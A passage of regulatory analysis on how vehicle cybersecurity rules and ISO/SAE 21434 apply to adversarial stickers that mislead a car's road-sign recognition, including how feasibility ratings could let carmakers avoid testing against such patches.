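The regulation applies less clearly to printed patches. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign touches none of them. The camera records the sign accurately, and the neural network makes the error. The annex doesn't mention adversarial patterns, so whether a carmaker has to include them in its assessment is open to interpretation.

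ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard from 2021, describes how to assess cybersecurity risks in vehicles. Engineers identify what needs protection and how someone could attack it. They rate the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, and how feasible each attack is. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies, and neither document sets a maximum violation rate for cars encountering patched signs. The outcome depends heavily on the feasibility rating. The tests on production cars would support a low rating for hiding attacks and a higher one for false signs. A carmaker that rated both as low could probably comply without road-testing a car against patches.
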